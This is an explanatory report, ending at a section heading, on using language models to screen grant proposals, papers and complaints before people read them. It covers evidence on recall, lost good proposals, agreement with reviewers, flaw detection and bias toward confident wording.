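# Language models that screen human input before overseers see it

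## Where language models decide what people read

Many journals, research funders, regulators and complaints offices receive more submissions than their staff can read carefully, and some have begun to have a language model read them first. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. It can follow an instruction such as "score this proposal from 1 to 6 against the criteria below". It takes over part of the work of editors, clerks and programme officers, who chose which submissions got a person's attention.

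Suppose a researcher uploads a grant proposal. Software extracts the text and places it in a prompt with the funder's criteria and a request for a score. The model returns a score of 4.2. Under the funder's rule, proposals that score 4.5 or above go to expert reviewers and the other applicants get a rejection email, so nobody who decides on funding opens this one. A complaint about a hospital might be handled similarly, except that the model writes a two-line summary instead of a score, and a busy official reads only the summary.

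In this report, a submission is any human input that passes through a language model before reaching an overseer, such as a paper, proposal, comment, complaint, report or objection. The overseer is the person or body meant to judge submissions or act on them. The screen is the language model together with the rule that turns its output into a decision about what people read.

The rule for rejecting proposals based on a model's scores matters as much as the choice of model. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 2,267 proposals to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they submitted each proposal several times with slightly different wording and averaged the scores, so that four scores of 4 and one of 5 would give 4.2.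 In one call with 752 proposals, human reviewers' scores averaged 4.09, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.83. Scores from Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that agreed best with the reviewers, averaged 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Rejecting proposals that scored below 4 would remove a large share of them using the reviewers' scores but hardly any using the model's. Scores like these can rank proposals but can't be used as marks on the human scale, so a funder that wants to remove the weakest fifth has to base its cutoff on rank.

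### Four forms of screen

The simplest form is a filter, which passes a submission on or holds it back. CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The Spanish funder "la Caixa" also filters proposals with language models, but people quickly check any that the models would reject, according to Thelwall and colleagues.

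A model that ranks submissions doesn't reject any of them, but overseers start at the top and run out of time. Submissions below the point where they stop go unread, just as they would if a filter had held them back.

Routing sends each submission to a queue, a department or a particular reader. Research funders already use software to match proposals with reviewers. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for funders, warns that the matching depends on how much data exists about each discipline, so it may favour experts from the more common fields. The choice of reviewer can change a proposal's chances. Outside science, a model might send a complaint about a dangerous drug dose to the billing department, where the person who reads it may not be able to act on it.

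The last form, the summary, replaces what people wrote with something shorter. A ministry that receives thousands of responses to a public consultation may read a digest of them and little else. Even if the digest reflects every submission, the overseer can miss individual points that people made.

Institutions can combine these forms, and the same model can serve several. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes an Open University project that set out to test four roles for language models in grant review. One role is triaging weak proposals, which is filtering, and another is drawing together the reviewers' opinions, which is summary. The other two, a third reviewer and a set of specialist scorers for criteria such as originality, produce scores that people can ignore or use to rank proposals.

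Funders often treat the early steps as administration. Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest that legitimate AI use might still be limited to the administrative tasks that staff have traditionally handled, with scientific peers judging content. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review by the Innovation Research Caucus for UKRI, supports using AI to pre-screen and classify applications but opposes using it for peer review and final funding decisions. This distinction is clear when software checks whether an applicant is eligible or has attached a budget, but much less clear when a model scores the quality of an idea, because a low pre-screening score is the final funding decision for that applicant.

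### What a screen can lose

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and its panel has time to read 50. A model scores all 100, and the funder sets a threshold so that the screen holds back the 50 proposals that score below it. Those 50 are the rejected set. Suppose also that the panel would have wanted 20 of the 100 if it had read them all.

| | Let through | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
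| Panel would have wanted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Panel would not have wanted | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The four wanted proposals that the screen rejected are false negatives. Recall is the share of wanted proposals that the screen lets through, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. A lower threshold can raise recall, but it also leaves more proposals to read.

The same screen was right about 46 of the 50 proposals it held back, or 92%. Both percentages are correct, but a vendor and a disappointed applicant would probably quote different ones. The panel sees 50 proposals and finds 16 it likes, but it can't tell that the screen held back four more it would have liked unless it reads some of the rejected proposals.

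### How science selects papers and proposals

Most research on screens concerns scientific papers and grant proposals, which people have long selected by peer review. An editor at a journal or conference asks a few specialists to report on a submitted manuscript, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Editors reject some manuscripts without consulting any specialist, which is called desk rejection. For funding agencies, UKRI's *Desk rejection shadow experiment post-experiment survey UPDATED* (2026) defines desk rejection as the removal by staff of applications "that are unlikely to succeed" before external review. Grant review usually involves a second group of experts, called the panel. In the UKRI calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, outside reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 6, and proposals with low averages went no further. Panel members then read the reviews,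 gave preliminary scores from 0 to 10, and met to agree on a final ranking without knowing how many proposals would be funded.

So human selection already involves filters and rankings. A language model at the start adds another, or replaces one, before any expert has looked at the text.

### Why screens are spreading

The main pressure on funders is the volume of applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies research funding in partnership with funders, gathered figures on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, so most of the growth came in the final year. Increases ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie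 fellowships for early-career researchers.

Geraint Rees of University College London and RoRI's director James Wilsdon, who published these figures in *Nature*, think AI explains much of the rise, which began soon after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI agents can now draft a whole application from a researcher's past papers and the funder's criteria. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. He and Wilsdon concede that nobody yet knows how much of the rise is due to AI. British figures suggest other causes too. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data* reports that applications to UKRI grew by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funds halved. If the two figures cover the same schemes, an applicant's chance of success has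 fallen to little more than a quarter of what it was, and much of that fall is due to there being fewer grants. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, adds that tight finances leave fewer calls open in some areas and put researchers under more pressure to succeed in those that remain.

In the same analysis, the share of applications that fell short of the quality standard for further consideration dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). This makes filtering harder, whether the ideas improved or only the prose. A funder can remove a fifth of applications and lose little if that fifth is plainly inadequate, but when only 5% fall short, a filter that removes half of all applications must hold back many that meet the standard, however well the model works.

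Rees and Wilsdon nevertheless want funders to use more AI. They think bans on AI-written applications are impossible to enforce, and propose that funders look less at the written proposal and more at the applicant's team and record, and use AI to build profiles and draw up shortlists. RoRI acknowledges the danger that such systems could direct even more money to people who have already succeeded and disadvantage early-career researchers and emerging fields.

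Publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. arXiv is an online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic scholarly standards. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Since October 2026 arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, which it calls a "stopgap". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

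The cap doesn't rely on a machine to judge content, and neither do some of arXiv's other recent rules, such as the requirement that new authors find an established author to endorse them. But a monthly limit delays an author's third paper whether it is good or bad, and an endorsement rule is hard on people without connections. A fair assessment of a language-model screen would compare it with these other ways to ration attention, since no institution in this position can have experts read everything carefully.

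A funder can save a great deal of time without a language model, and UKRI's reform plan, announced in September 2026, includes many ways to do so. UKRI has committed to cutting grant processing times by at least half by 2031, and it is bringing together eight measures from October 2026. It will limit applications more often where it expects a very large number, by arrangement with research organisations, and it will put money for government priorities into larger and longer grants. Programme directors will have more freedom to choose how to assess a call, and UKRI will try out scoring against several weighted criteria. Applicants for higher-risk awards may face an interview. In suitable calls, applicants will assess one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. A pilot of that method cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher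 Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

The other two measures concern screening itself. UKRI staff will test an initial triage that includes desk rejection, and UKRI will explore AI-assisted assessment. In a "shadow experiment" with RoRI, staff score applications but reject none, so that UKRI can compare their scores with those of external reviewers. The work on AI starts with a retrospective trial, which will compare a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI can use either design to find out how many good proposals a screen would reject before the screen affects any applicant.

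### Why the best evidence comes from science

UKRI can run such a trial because it has kept records of its decisions. Most institutions that install a filter cannot learn what they miss, because nobody judges the submissions it holds back. Funders and journals have archives of experts' scores for both failed and successful submissions, so a researcher can run a model on the same texts years later. Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 proposals from four calls in 2023, with scores from individual reviewers and, for shortlisted proposals, from panel members. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) used applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which had become public through a freedom of information request.

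Papers and proposals are also well suited to testing whether wording affects a model's scores. A researcher can rewrite a paper in plainer or more confident language, leave its methods and results unchanged, and have the same model score both versions. If the scores differ by more than they do between repeated runs on one version, the wording caused the difference. This test is difficult with human reviewers because they would recognise the second version.

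The record is an imperfect standard of truth, because experts disagree sharply about proposals and no independent measure of quality exists to settle who is right. Thelwall and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.24 between individual reviewers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Panel members agreed more, at 0.38, perhaps partly because they had all seen the same reviews before scoring. So when a model and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be the one in error. Confidentiality also limits the evidence. UKRI let the researchers use its proposals only in a secure environment without internet access, which restricted them to small and medium-sized models that run offline, and it supplied only two sections of each proposal. Larger models with the full text might do better.

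Complaints, incident reports and objections differ from grant proposals in several ways. A funder with a fixed budget must reject most applicants, but a complaints body is supposed to deal with every valid complaint. Researchers write for a living and know the criteria, while a patient or an employee may be writing a complaint for the first time, possibly in a second language. Reviewers can judge a proposal mostly from its text, but someone has to check what happened to establish whether an incident report is true. Few complaints offices have several independent expert scores for each case. A single unread warning can matter more than all the other submissions. A report may also concern the overseer's own conduct or, where people report problems with AI, the model that screens their reports.

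## How many good submissions a screen loses

A screen can mistakenly let through a weak submission, and someone then spends time reading and rejecting it. It can also hold back a good one, which nobody reads, and that mistake usually goes unnoticed.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues argue that funders should judge a screen mainly by its recall. Reviewers can correct a false positive, meaning a weak submission that the screen lets through, but they never see a false negative, which the paper calls an irrecoverable loss. "Irrecoverable" is a little too strong, since applicants can try another funder and a funder can reopen a call. CRANE, the network that used AI to reject half the proposals in its cybersecurity call, has since promised to review all of them again, according to Times Higher Education's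 *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). But it did so after a public backlash, and an applicant who gets an ordinary rejection email has no reason to protest publicly.

A very lenient screen can also harm good proposals. Sandström and Thelwall cite a personal communication that reviewers turn down nine out of ten of UKRI's requests. Each weak proposal that gets through uses up some of the reviews that people do agree to write, which can leave good proposals with hurried or less expert reviewers.

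### Setting a threshold from the costs

Two ratios describe how a screen handles this trade-off:

Precision = wanted submissions let through ÷ all submissions let through

Recall = wanted submissions let through ÷ all wanted submissions

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. How far to lower it depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that the overseer would want a particular submission, W the cost of reading an unwanted one and L the cost of losing a wanted one. Letting the submission through has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding it back has an expected cost of p × L. The screen should let it through whenever

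p > W ÷ (W + L), which equals 1 ÷ (1 + R), where R = L ÷ W.

If losing a good proposal is four times as bad as reading a weak one, the screen should hold back only proposals with less than a 20% chance of being wanted. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit falls to 5%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

The institution has to choose R, and the right value depends on the stakes. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions alone might be acceptable for small grants, where expert review would cost too much relative to the money awarded. A hospital would presumably choose a far higher R for reports of dangerous equipment.

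The formula also needs the probability that a panel would want the proposal. A model's raw score, such as 4.86 out of 6, doesn't give that probability by itself. A funder can estimate it only from past decisions, by checking how often proposals with similar scores succeeded.

### A test on 959 Indian proposals

Nagarajappa and colleagues made the most direct count of false negatives, using 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A screening committee had selected 323 of them for peer review and rejected the other 636. They compared those decisions with the results of two automatic methods applied to the proposals' stated objectives.

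One method was keyword matching. The researchers listed terms that reflected the programme's preference for policy research over technology development, and a fixed rule classified each proposal by the terms it contained. The other method used a structured prompt to ask a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

| | Keyword matching | Language model |
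|---|---|---|
| Proposals let through | 370 | 244 |
| Wanted proposals let through | 255 | 148 |
| Wanted proposals held back | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 81% | 72% |

The language model held back more than half of the proposals the committee wanted. Its 72% accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because most proposals were unwanted. A screen that rejected all 959 would have been 66% accurate, with a recall of zero.

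Some of the gap arises because the model let through only 244 proposals, which would have limited its recall to 76% even if all of them had been wanted. But this strictness can't explain the whole gap. To match the keyword method at 370 proposals, the model would have needed 107 of its next 126 proposals to be wanted, or 85%, whereas only 61% of the first 244 were.

Compared with reading everything, the language model would have spared reviewers 540 unwanted proposals but lost 175 wanted ones. That is worthwhile only if losing a wanted proposal is less than about three times as bad as reading an unwanted one. The keyword method would have spared them 521 unwanted proposals and lost 68 wanted ones, which raises the threshold to nearly eight times.

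The two methods also disagreed on 314 of the 959 proposals, about a third. A funder who read everything that either method let through would read 464 proposals instead of 959. Recall would be at least 79%, and could be much higher, depending on how many of the keyword method's 68 false negatives the language model caught.

These figures are weak evidence about language models in general. The paper doesn't name the model, so nobody can tell how it compares with current ones. To make the filter conservative, the researchers also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and they don't report how many of the 175 losses came from those rules. A model that sees only the objectives can't find relevance that an applicant explained elsewhere. The keyword lists were made by hand for this programme, so they drew on expert knowledge that the model may have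 lacked, and they might do worse on another call.

The task also suited keywords, because the committee was asking whether proposals fitted the programme. Vocabulary is a good clue to topic, though much less so to whether a study is well designed.

### How closely models agree with reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues tested how well language models rank funding proposals by quality. They used 2,267 proposals from two British funding councils within UKRI, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Gemma 3 27B did best when the researchers averaged ten runs. The table shows its average rank correlations over the four funding calls.

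| Human scores | Model with the average human score | Model with individuals | Individuals with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model does slightly worse than an individual reviewer, scoring 0.19 against 0.24. The 0.26 in the first row can't be fairly compared with 0.24, because it measures agreement with an average of several reviewers, which is less noisy than one reviewer's score and therefore easier to agree with. If a funder took two proposals at random and picked the one with the higher model score, that choice would match the reviewers' average ranking between 57% and 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

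The gap was much wider for panel members, perhaps partly because they had all read the same reviews. Panel members also scored only shortlisted proposals, which may have lowered the model's correlation with them, since correlations tend to fall when the weakest cases are missing. The gap also varied between calls. In one ESRC call, the model's average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.17, close to the reviewers' average correlation with each other of 0.19. In one EPSRC call, the figures were 0.20 and 0.30.

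Because of UKRI's confidentiality rules, all six were small or medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. The smallest, with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did much worse than the 27-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, which write out their reasoning before answering, also did worse than Gemma. The models were also prompted to judge the team, the budget and ethics without receiving those sections, so the comparison with human reviewers is somewhat unfair to the models.

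Sandström and Thelwall found a similar level of agreement on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. They had six open-weight models each score every application five times on the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The models' average correlation with the expert scores was 0.22, and the highest was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B. For 26 applications that two expert panels had scored, the correlation between the panels was 0.62, though with so few cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

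Gemma's correlation was 0.33 with only the title and summary and 0.24 with the full text, but across the models neither version was clearly better. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. A model may, for instance, have picked up which topics and methods experts tend to like. A screen using such a model would risk losing a proposal with an unfashionable topic and an excellent design, because the proposal's strengths are in the part of the text that hardly affects the score.

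The models also agreed more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts. Averaging several models improved the results slightly, but a funder that uses a second model to check the first should expect the two to share some mistakes.

### What happens when a proposal has a known flaw

Correlations don't show whether a model notices what is wrong with a proposal. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested this by damaging six real EPSRC applications with 42 kinds of change, such as inflating a budget, removing a key member of the team, compressing the timetable or deleting the explanation of an acronym. An open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed the damaged versions. Three other models compared each review with a description of the change and voted on whether the review had criticised it.

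The reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws, but the rate depended on how the researchers organised the work. The model scored 0.29, where 1 means catching every flaw, when it reviewed groups of related sections separately. It scored 0.17 when it reviewed the whole proposal at once, and the same in a more expensive setup where it played five reviewers and a chair.

The type of flaw mattered more. The detection score was 0.41 when the proposal no longer matched the aims of the call, but only 0.06 for flaws in clarity. However, the researchers had created the mismatches by editing the call document, not the proposal. When the model reviewed whole proposals, it detected 6 of 674 clarity flaws. Thorne and colleagues think that models fill in missing explanations from context instead of asking for them.

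A model that misses flaws lets weak proposals through and also hurts good ones. If it gives the same score whether or not the budget makes sense, an applicant who planned the budget carefully gets no credit for it, and the proposal is more likely to fall below the threshold for an unrelated reason.

Another source of error is that a model can give different scores to the same text. Thorne and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from this and how much came from real differences between versions. Real differences accounted for only 14% of the variation in whole-proposal reviews and 50% in section-by-section reviews. A funder that uses one whole-proposal score could therefore hold back a submission that a second run would have let through. If runs vary independently, averaging ten would raise the 14% to about 62%, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the model makes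 every time.

The test shows that a fluent review is poor evidence that the model checked the proposal. It can't show how often today's best models would miss such flaws, because it used six proposals from one computer science department and one model family, and some of the changes were artificial.

### Other models, and comparing proposals in pairs

Two tests used more elaborate methods and had better results. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, studied requests for experiment time at the Spallation Neutron Source, a physics facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, pick the better of two proposals at a time, then built a ranking from its picks.

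N proposals form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so a round of 50 needs 1,225 comparisons. People could hardly do that many, but the model would do them for less than $6 at the paper's estimate of $0.0046 each. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking players from match results. It gives each proposal a strength, s, and assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ).

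The rank correlation with the human ranking was typically around 0.6, far above the 0.26 in the UKRI study, though it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 over 20 rounds of applications for time on three instruments. The stronger model and the pairwise method may both have contributed to the difference. The proposals were also more alike, since every proposal in a round was for the same instrument.

The figure is probably somewhat too high, though, because the researchers broke ties in the human ranking with the model's scores and ties in the model's ranking with the human scores, which made the two rankings slightly more alike. They also report that the correlation rises to 0.5 or more in every round after they remove the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements. Removing large disagreements naturally raises the correlation, but a screen can't benefit from this, because the proposals it loses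 are those that people would have ranked high and the model ranked low.

Ding and colleagues also compared both rankings with the papers that later came out of accepted proposals. On their measure, a ranking unrelated to publication would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47 at one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 at another. They correctly conclude that the model is no worse than people at finding proposals that lead to publications, but neither ranking was much use for this. Rejected proposals got no experiment time, so we can't tell from these data what the facility missed by turning them down.

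The other test comes from Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers pick about 15 for closer study by experts. The funder's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents wrote background analyses, and a final agent then made more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons between proposals. The system ranked a full pool in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process.

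The organisation ran the system on more than 200 applications from four past years and found that it matched the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually won funding. The test was harder for the AI than for the reviewers, because a proposal normally had to get past them to win funding. But the article doesn't name the model or give a recall figure, and with so few awards a year, a difference of several good proposals could be due to chance.

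The system's shortlists also differed somewhat from the human ones. Stanford Impact Labs thinks the differences might affect certain fields or methods more than others, and it can't yet tell whether the differences reflect bias or better judgement. It still has people review every proposal.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. UKRI could include them in its planned comparison of AI conclusions with past funding decisions, if it can solve the confidentiality problem that kept them out of the earlier study.

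### From a correlation to a number of lost proposals

A funder that knows only the correlation between a model's scores and the quality of proposals can still estimate how many good proposals a screen would lose. The simplest way is to assume that scores and quality follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each follows a bell curve and the correlation alone describes how they are related. For now, the estimate here uses the reviewers' average score as the measure of quality, and the correlation of 0.26 from the UKRI study.

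If both scores are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best tenth of proposals starts at 1.28 and has an average quality of about 1.75. The model's expected score for such a proposal is 0.26 × 1.75, or about 0.46, which is only slightly above the middle. Individual scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.97.

If the screen holds back the lower half, it loses every proposal that scores below 0. For a typical member of the best tenth, that is 0.46 ÷ 0.97 = 0.47 standard deviations below the expected score, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean about 32% of the time. If the screen holds back only the lowest tenth, the proposal has to score below −1.28, which is 1.8 standard deviations below expectation, and this happens about 4% of the time. (Strictly, a rank correlation of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary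 correlation of 0.27 under this model, which would reduce the 32% to 31%.)

So a screen this weak does only moderate harm when it removes a few proposals, but a lot when it removes half. Random removal would lose 10% of the good proposals in the first case and 50% in the second. The hypothetical screen described earlier held back half of 100 proposals and kept 16 of the 20 that the panel wanted. To do that, it would need a correlation of a little over 0.5. With a correlation of 0.26, it would keep about 13.

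According to CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, the network's call offered about £580,000 in awards of up to £50,000, enough for 11 of the largest awards. Suppose a similar call attracts 120 proposals, 12 of which deserve funding. A screen with a correlation of 0.26 that rejects half the proposals would leave about four of the 12 unread. CRANE's own tool may have been better or worse. Once the network finishes its new review, it can count the proposals that the tool rejected but the reviewers want.

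In the same model, the share of submissions a weak screen should hold back falls quickly as losing a wanted submission becomes worse relative to reading an unwanted one. Suppose a tenth of all submissions are wanted. If losing one is 19 times as bad as reading an unwanted one, the screen should hold back only submissions with less than a 5% chance of being wanted. With a correlation of 0.26, those are the lowest-scoring 12%. If losing one is 49 times as bad, the threshold drops to 2%, and only about one submission in 300 scores low enough, because the scores carry so little information that even a submission with a very low score has a real chance of being wanted.

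These figures assume that the relation is equally strong across the whole scale. A model might easily recognise hopeless proposals but be unable to rank decent ones, and then removing the lowest tenth would be safer than the calculation suggests. Or it might consistently give low scores to a particular kind of good proposal, and then screening would be more dangerous for those applicants. An overall correlation can't show whether a model does either.

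### Noise in the expert scores

The calculation so far has treated the reviewers' average as the truth. But reviewers agree with one another only at 0.24, so some of the disagreement between the model and the reviewers must be the reviewers' error.

If each reviewer's score is a view that reviewers share plus an independent personal error, and two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, then one reviewer's score correlates with the shared view at √0.24, or 0.49. The average of three reviewers' scores is more reliable. By the standard formula, its reliability is 3 × 0.24 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.49, so it correlates with the shared view at √0.49, or 0.70.

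Dividing by these values removes the effect of the reviewers' noise. Gemma 3 27B's correlation with the average score becomes 0.26 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.37. Its correlation with individual reviewers, 0.186 before rounding, becomes 0.186 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.38. The two results are close, so 0.38 is a reasonable estimate of the model's correlation with the view that reviewers share. The table shows the share of the best tenth of submissions that a screen would lose at different correlations.

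| Basis for holding back proposals | Correlation | Lowest tenth | Lowest fifth | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Model, with reviewers' average as the truth | 0.26 | 4% | 9% | 32% |
| Model, corrected for reviewers' noise | 0.38 | 2% | 5% | 24% |
| One human reviewer, with the same correction | 0.49 | 1% | 3% | 17% |

Under the same correction, even a perfect judge of the shared view would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the average of three reviewers. A better model that reached 0.5 in UKRI's data would therefore be doing very well.

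The correction may overstate the model's accuracy because it assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors. If both give higher scores to fluent prose or fashionable topics, part of their agreement is a shared mistake, and the model's correlation with real quality is lower than 0.38. The shared view is also only the average opinion that a very large number of reviewers would have, and they could all be wrong about an unusual idea.

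### When people review what is left

A funder with a fixed budget would reject some good proposals even without a screen, so the loss at the screen overstates the loss to the programme as a whole. Suppose the funder can pay for a fifth of all applications and chooses them by the reviewers' average score. Under the assumptions above, with a correlation of 0.38 for the model and independent errors throughout, the calculation gives these results.

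| Procedure | Human reviews per application | Share of the best tenth that wins funding |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers read every application | 3 | 69% |
| Two reviewers read every application | 2 | 62% |
| Model removes half, three reviewers read the rest | 1.5 | 64% |
| One reviewer reads every application | 1 | 51% |
| Lottery removes half, three reviewers read the rest | 1.5 | 45% |

Three human reviewers already miss 31% of the best tenth of proposals. If the model screens proposals first, it removes 24% of the best tenth before anyone reads them, but the share of the best tenth that wins funding falls by only five percentage points. The drop is smaller because some of the proposals it removes would have failed anyway, and those that remain face fewer competitors. Using the model and then three reviewers does slightly better than having two reviewers read every proposal, and it needs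 a quarter fewer reviews.

This is a serious argument for screening, and it works even with a mediocre model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A reviewer's personal dislike of a proposal affects one application, and the applicant will probably meet different reviewers next time, but a model that undervalues a certain kind of proposal will do so in every funding call that uses it, so the same people will lose each time. Real data could show how much this matters. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the page of the project behind the UKRI study, lists simulating review with model scores and investigating the effects on equality and diversity among its aims.

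The argument also fails where there is no fixed number of places. If a screen holds back a valid complaint, no other complaint takes its place, so nothing offsets the loss. Missing a good submission is also likely to be much worse, relative to reading a poor one, when the submissions are complaints. If a tenth of complaints are serious and missing one is 49 times as bad as reading a trivial one, even a model with a correlation of 0.38 should hold back only the lowest-scoring 5%, which would save the staff very little reading. The 0.38 figure is an estimate for research proposals, so a complaints office would have to measure its own model's correlation, using human judgements on a sample of complaints that includes some the screen would hold back.

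## Bias toward confident and polished writing

A screen does more damage when its mistakes repeatedly affect the same people, which can happen when wording influences its scores. Style bias is a change in score caused by wording when the content stays the same. Suppose a model scores "our data appear to show a 12% fall" below "our data clearly show a 12% fall", though both sentences describe the same table. Cautious writers will then be at a disadvantage wherever that model screens submissions.

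Researchers test for this bias by comparing a model's scores for several versions of one text. They can't detect it from ordinary submissions, because people who write differently usually say different things too.

### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the authors' names. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then rewrote every paper in four ways: more confident, less confident, closer to native English and closer to non-native English.

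The confidence versions differ mainly in hedges and boosters. Hedges, such as "may", "suggests" or "likely", weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly" and "certainly", strengthen it. The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the less confident versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. So the confident versions were fairly close to how these researchers normally write, while the less confident versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals.

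The researchers told the model to leave results, numbers, citations and technical terms unchanged when rewriting. To check that it had, they compared each version with the original by meaning and vocabulary, and found similarities above 0.99, where 1 means identical. They also used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether two texts agree on the facts. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. These checks would catch a missing experiment, but they are less good at catching a small change in the strength of a claim. The similarity in meaning was 0.998 for the hedged versions, so that measure hardly registered the extra hedges.

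Six models then reviewed the papers one version at a time and rated each version from 1 to 10. A rating above 4.5 counted as acceptance. All figures in the table are percentages of the 504 papers.

| Reviewing model | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Same rating | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 72 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
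| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 37 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 9 | 39 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 36 | 10 | 55 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 26 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

All six models favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). In 85% of cases the two ratings were at most one point apart, but even a small difference can change the outcome for a paper near the threshold.

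Some of the decisions changed by chance, since a model can rate the same text differently on two occasions. The native and non-native versions help estimate how many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated those equally on average but accepted only one of the two for 16% of papers, split almost evenly between them. Chance reversals like these cancel out over many papers, but confident wording still gained acceptance over hedged wording for a net 18% of papers.

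Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, but only because they rated nearly every paper far above the threshold. A funder using such a model would have to set its cutoff by rank, as with the UKRI proposals. The half-point average gap between Gemma's ratings of the two versions could then move a paper far down the list.

In the earlier calculation, a screen with a correlation of 0.38 that holds back the lower-scoring half of proposals loses about 24% of the best tenth. If cautious wording lowers a proposal's score by half a standard deviation (an assumed figure), the screen loses about 43% of cautious writers' best proposals. For a screen that removes only the lowest-scoring tenth, the loss rises from about 2% to 6%.

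The models also marked soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately. All six gave the confident versions better marks for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three gave them better marks for clarity. This suggests that confident wording did more than make the papers easier to read, since that should mainly have raised the marks for clarity. The effect remained when the researchers tried shorter review instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

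### Hedges matter more than boosters

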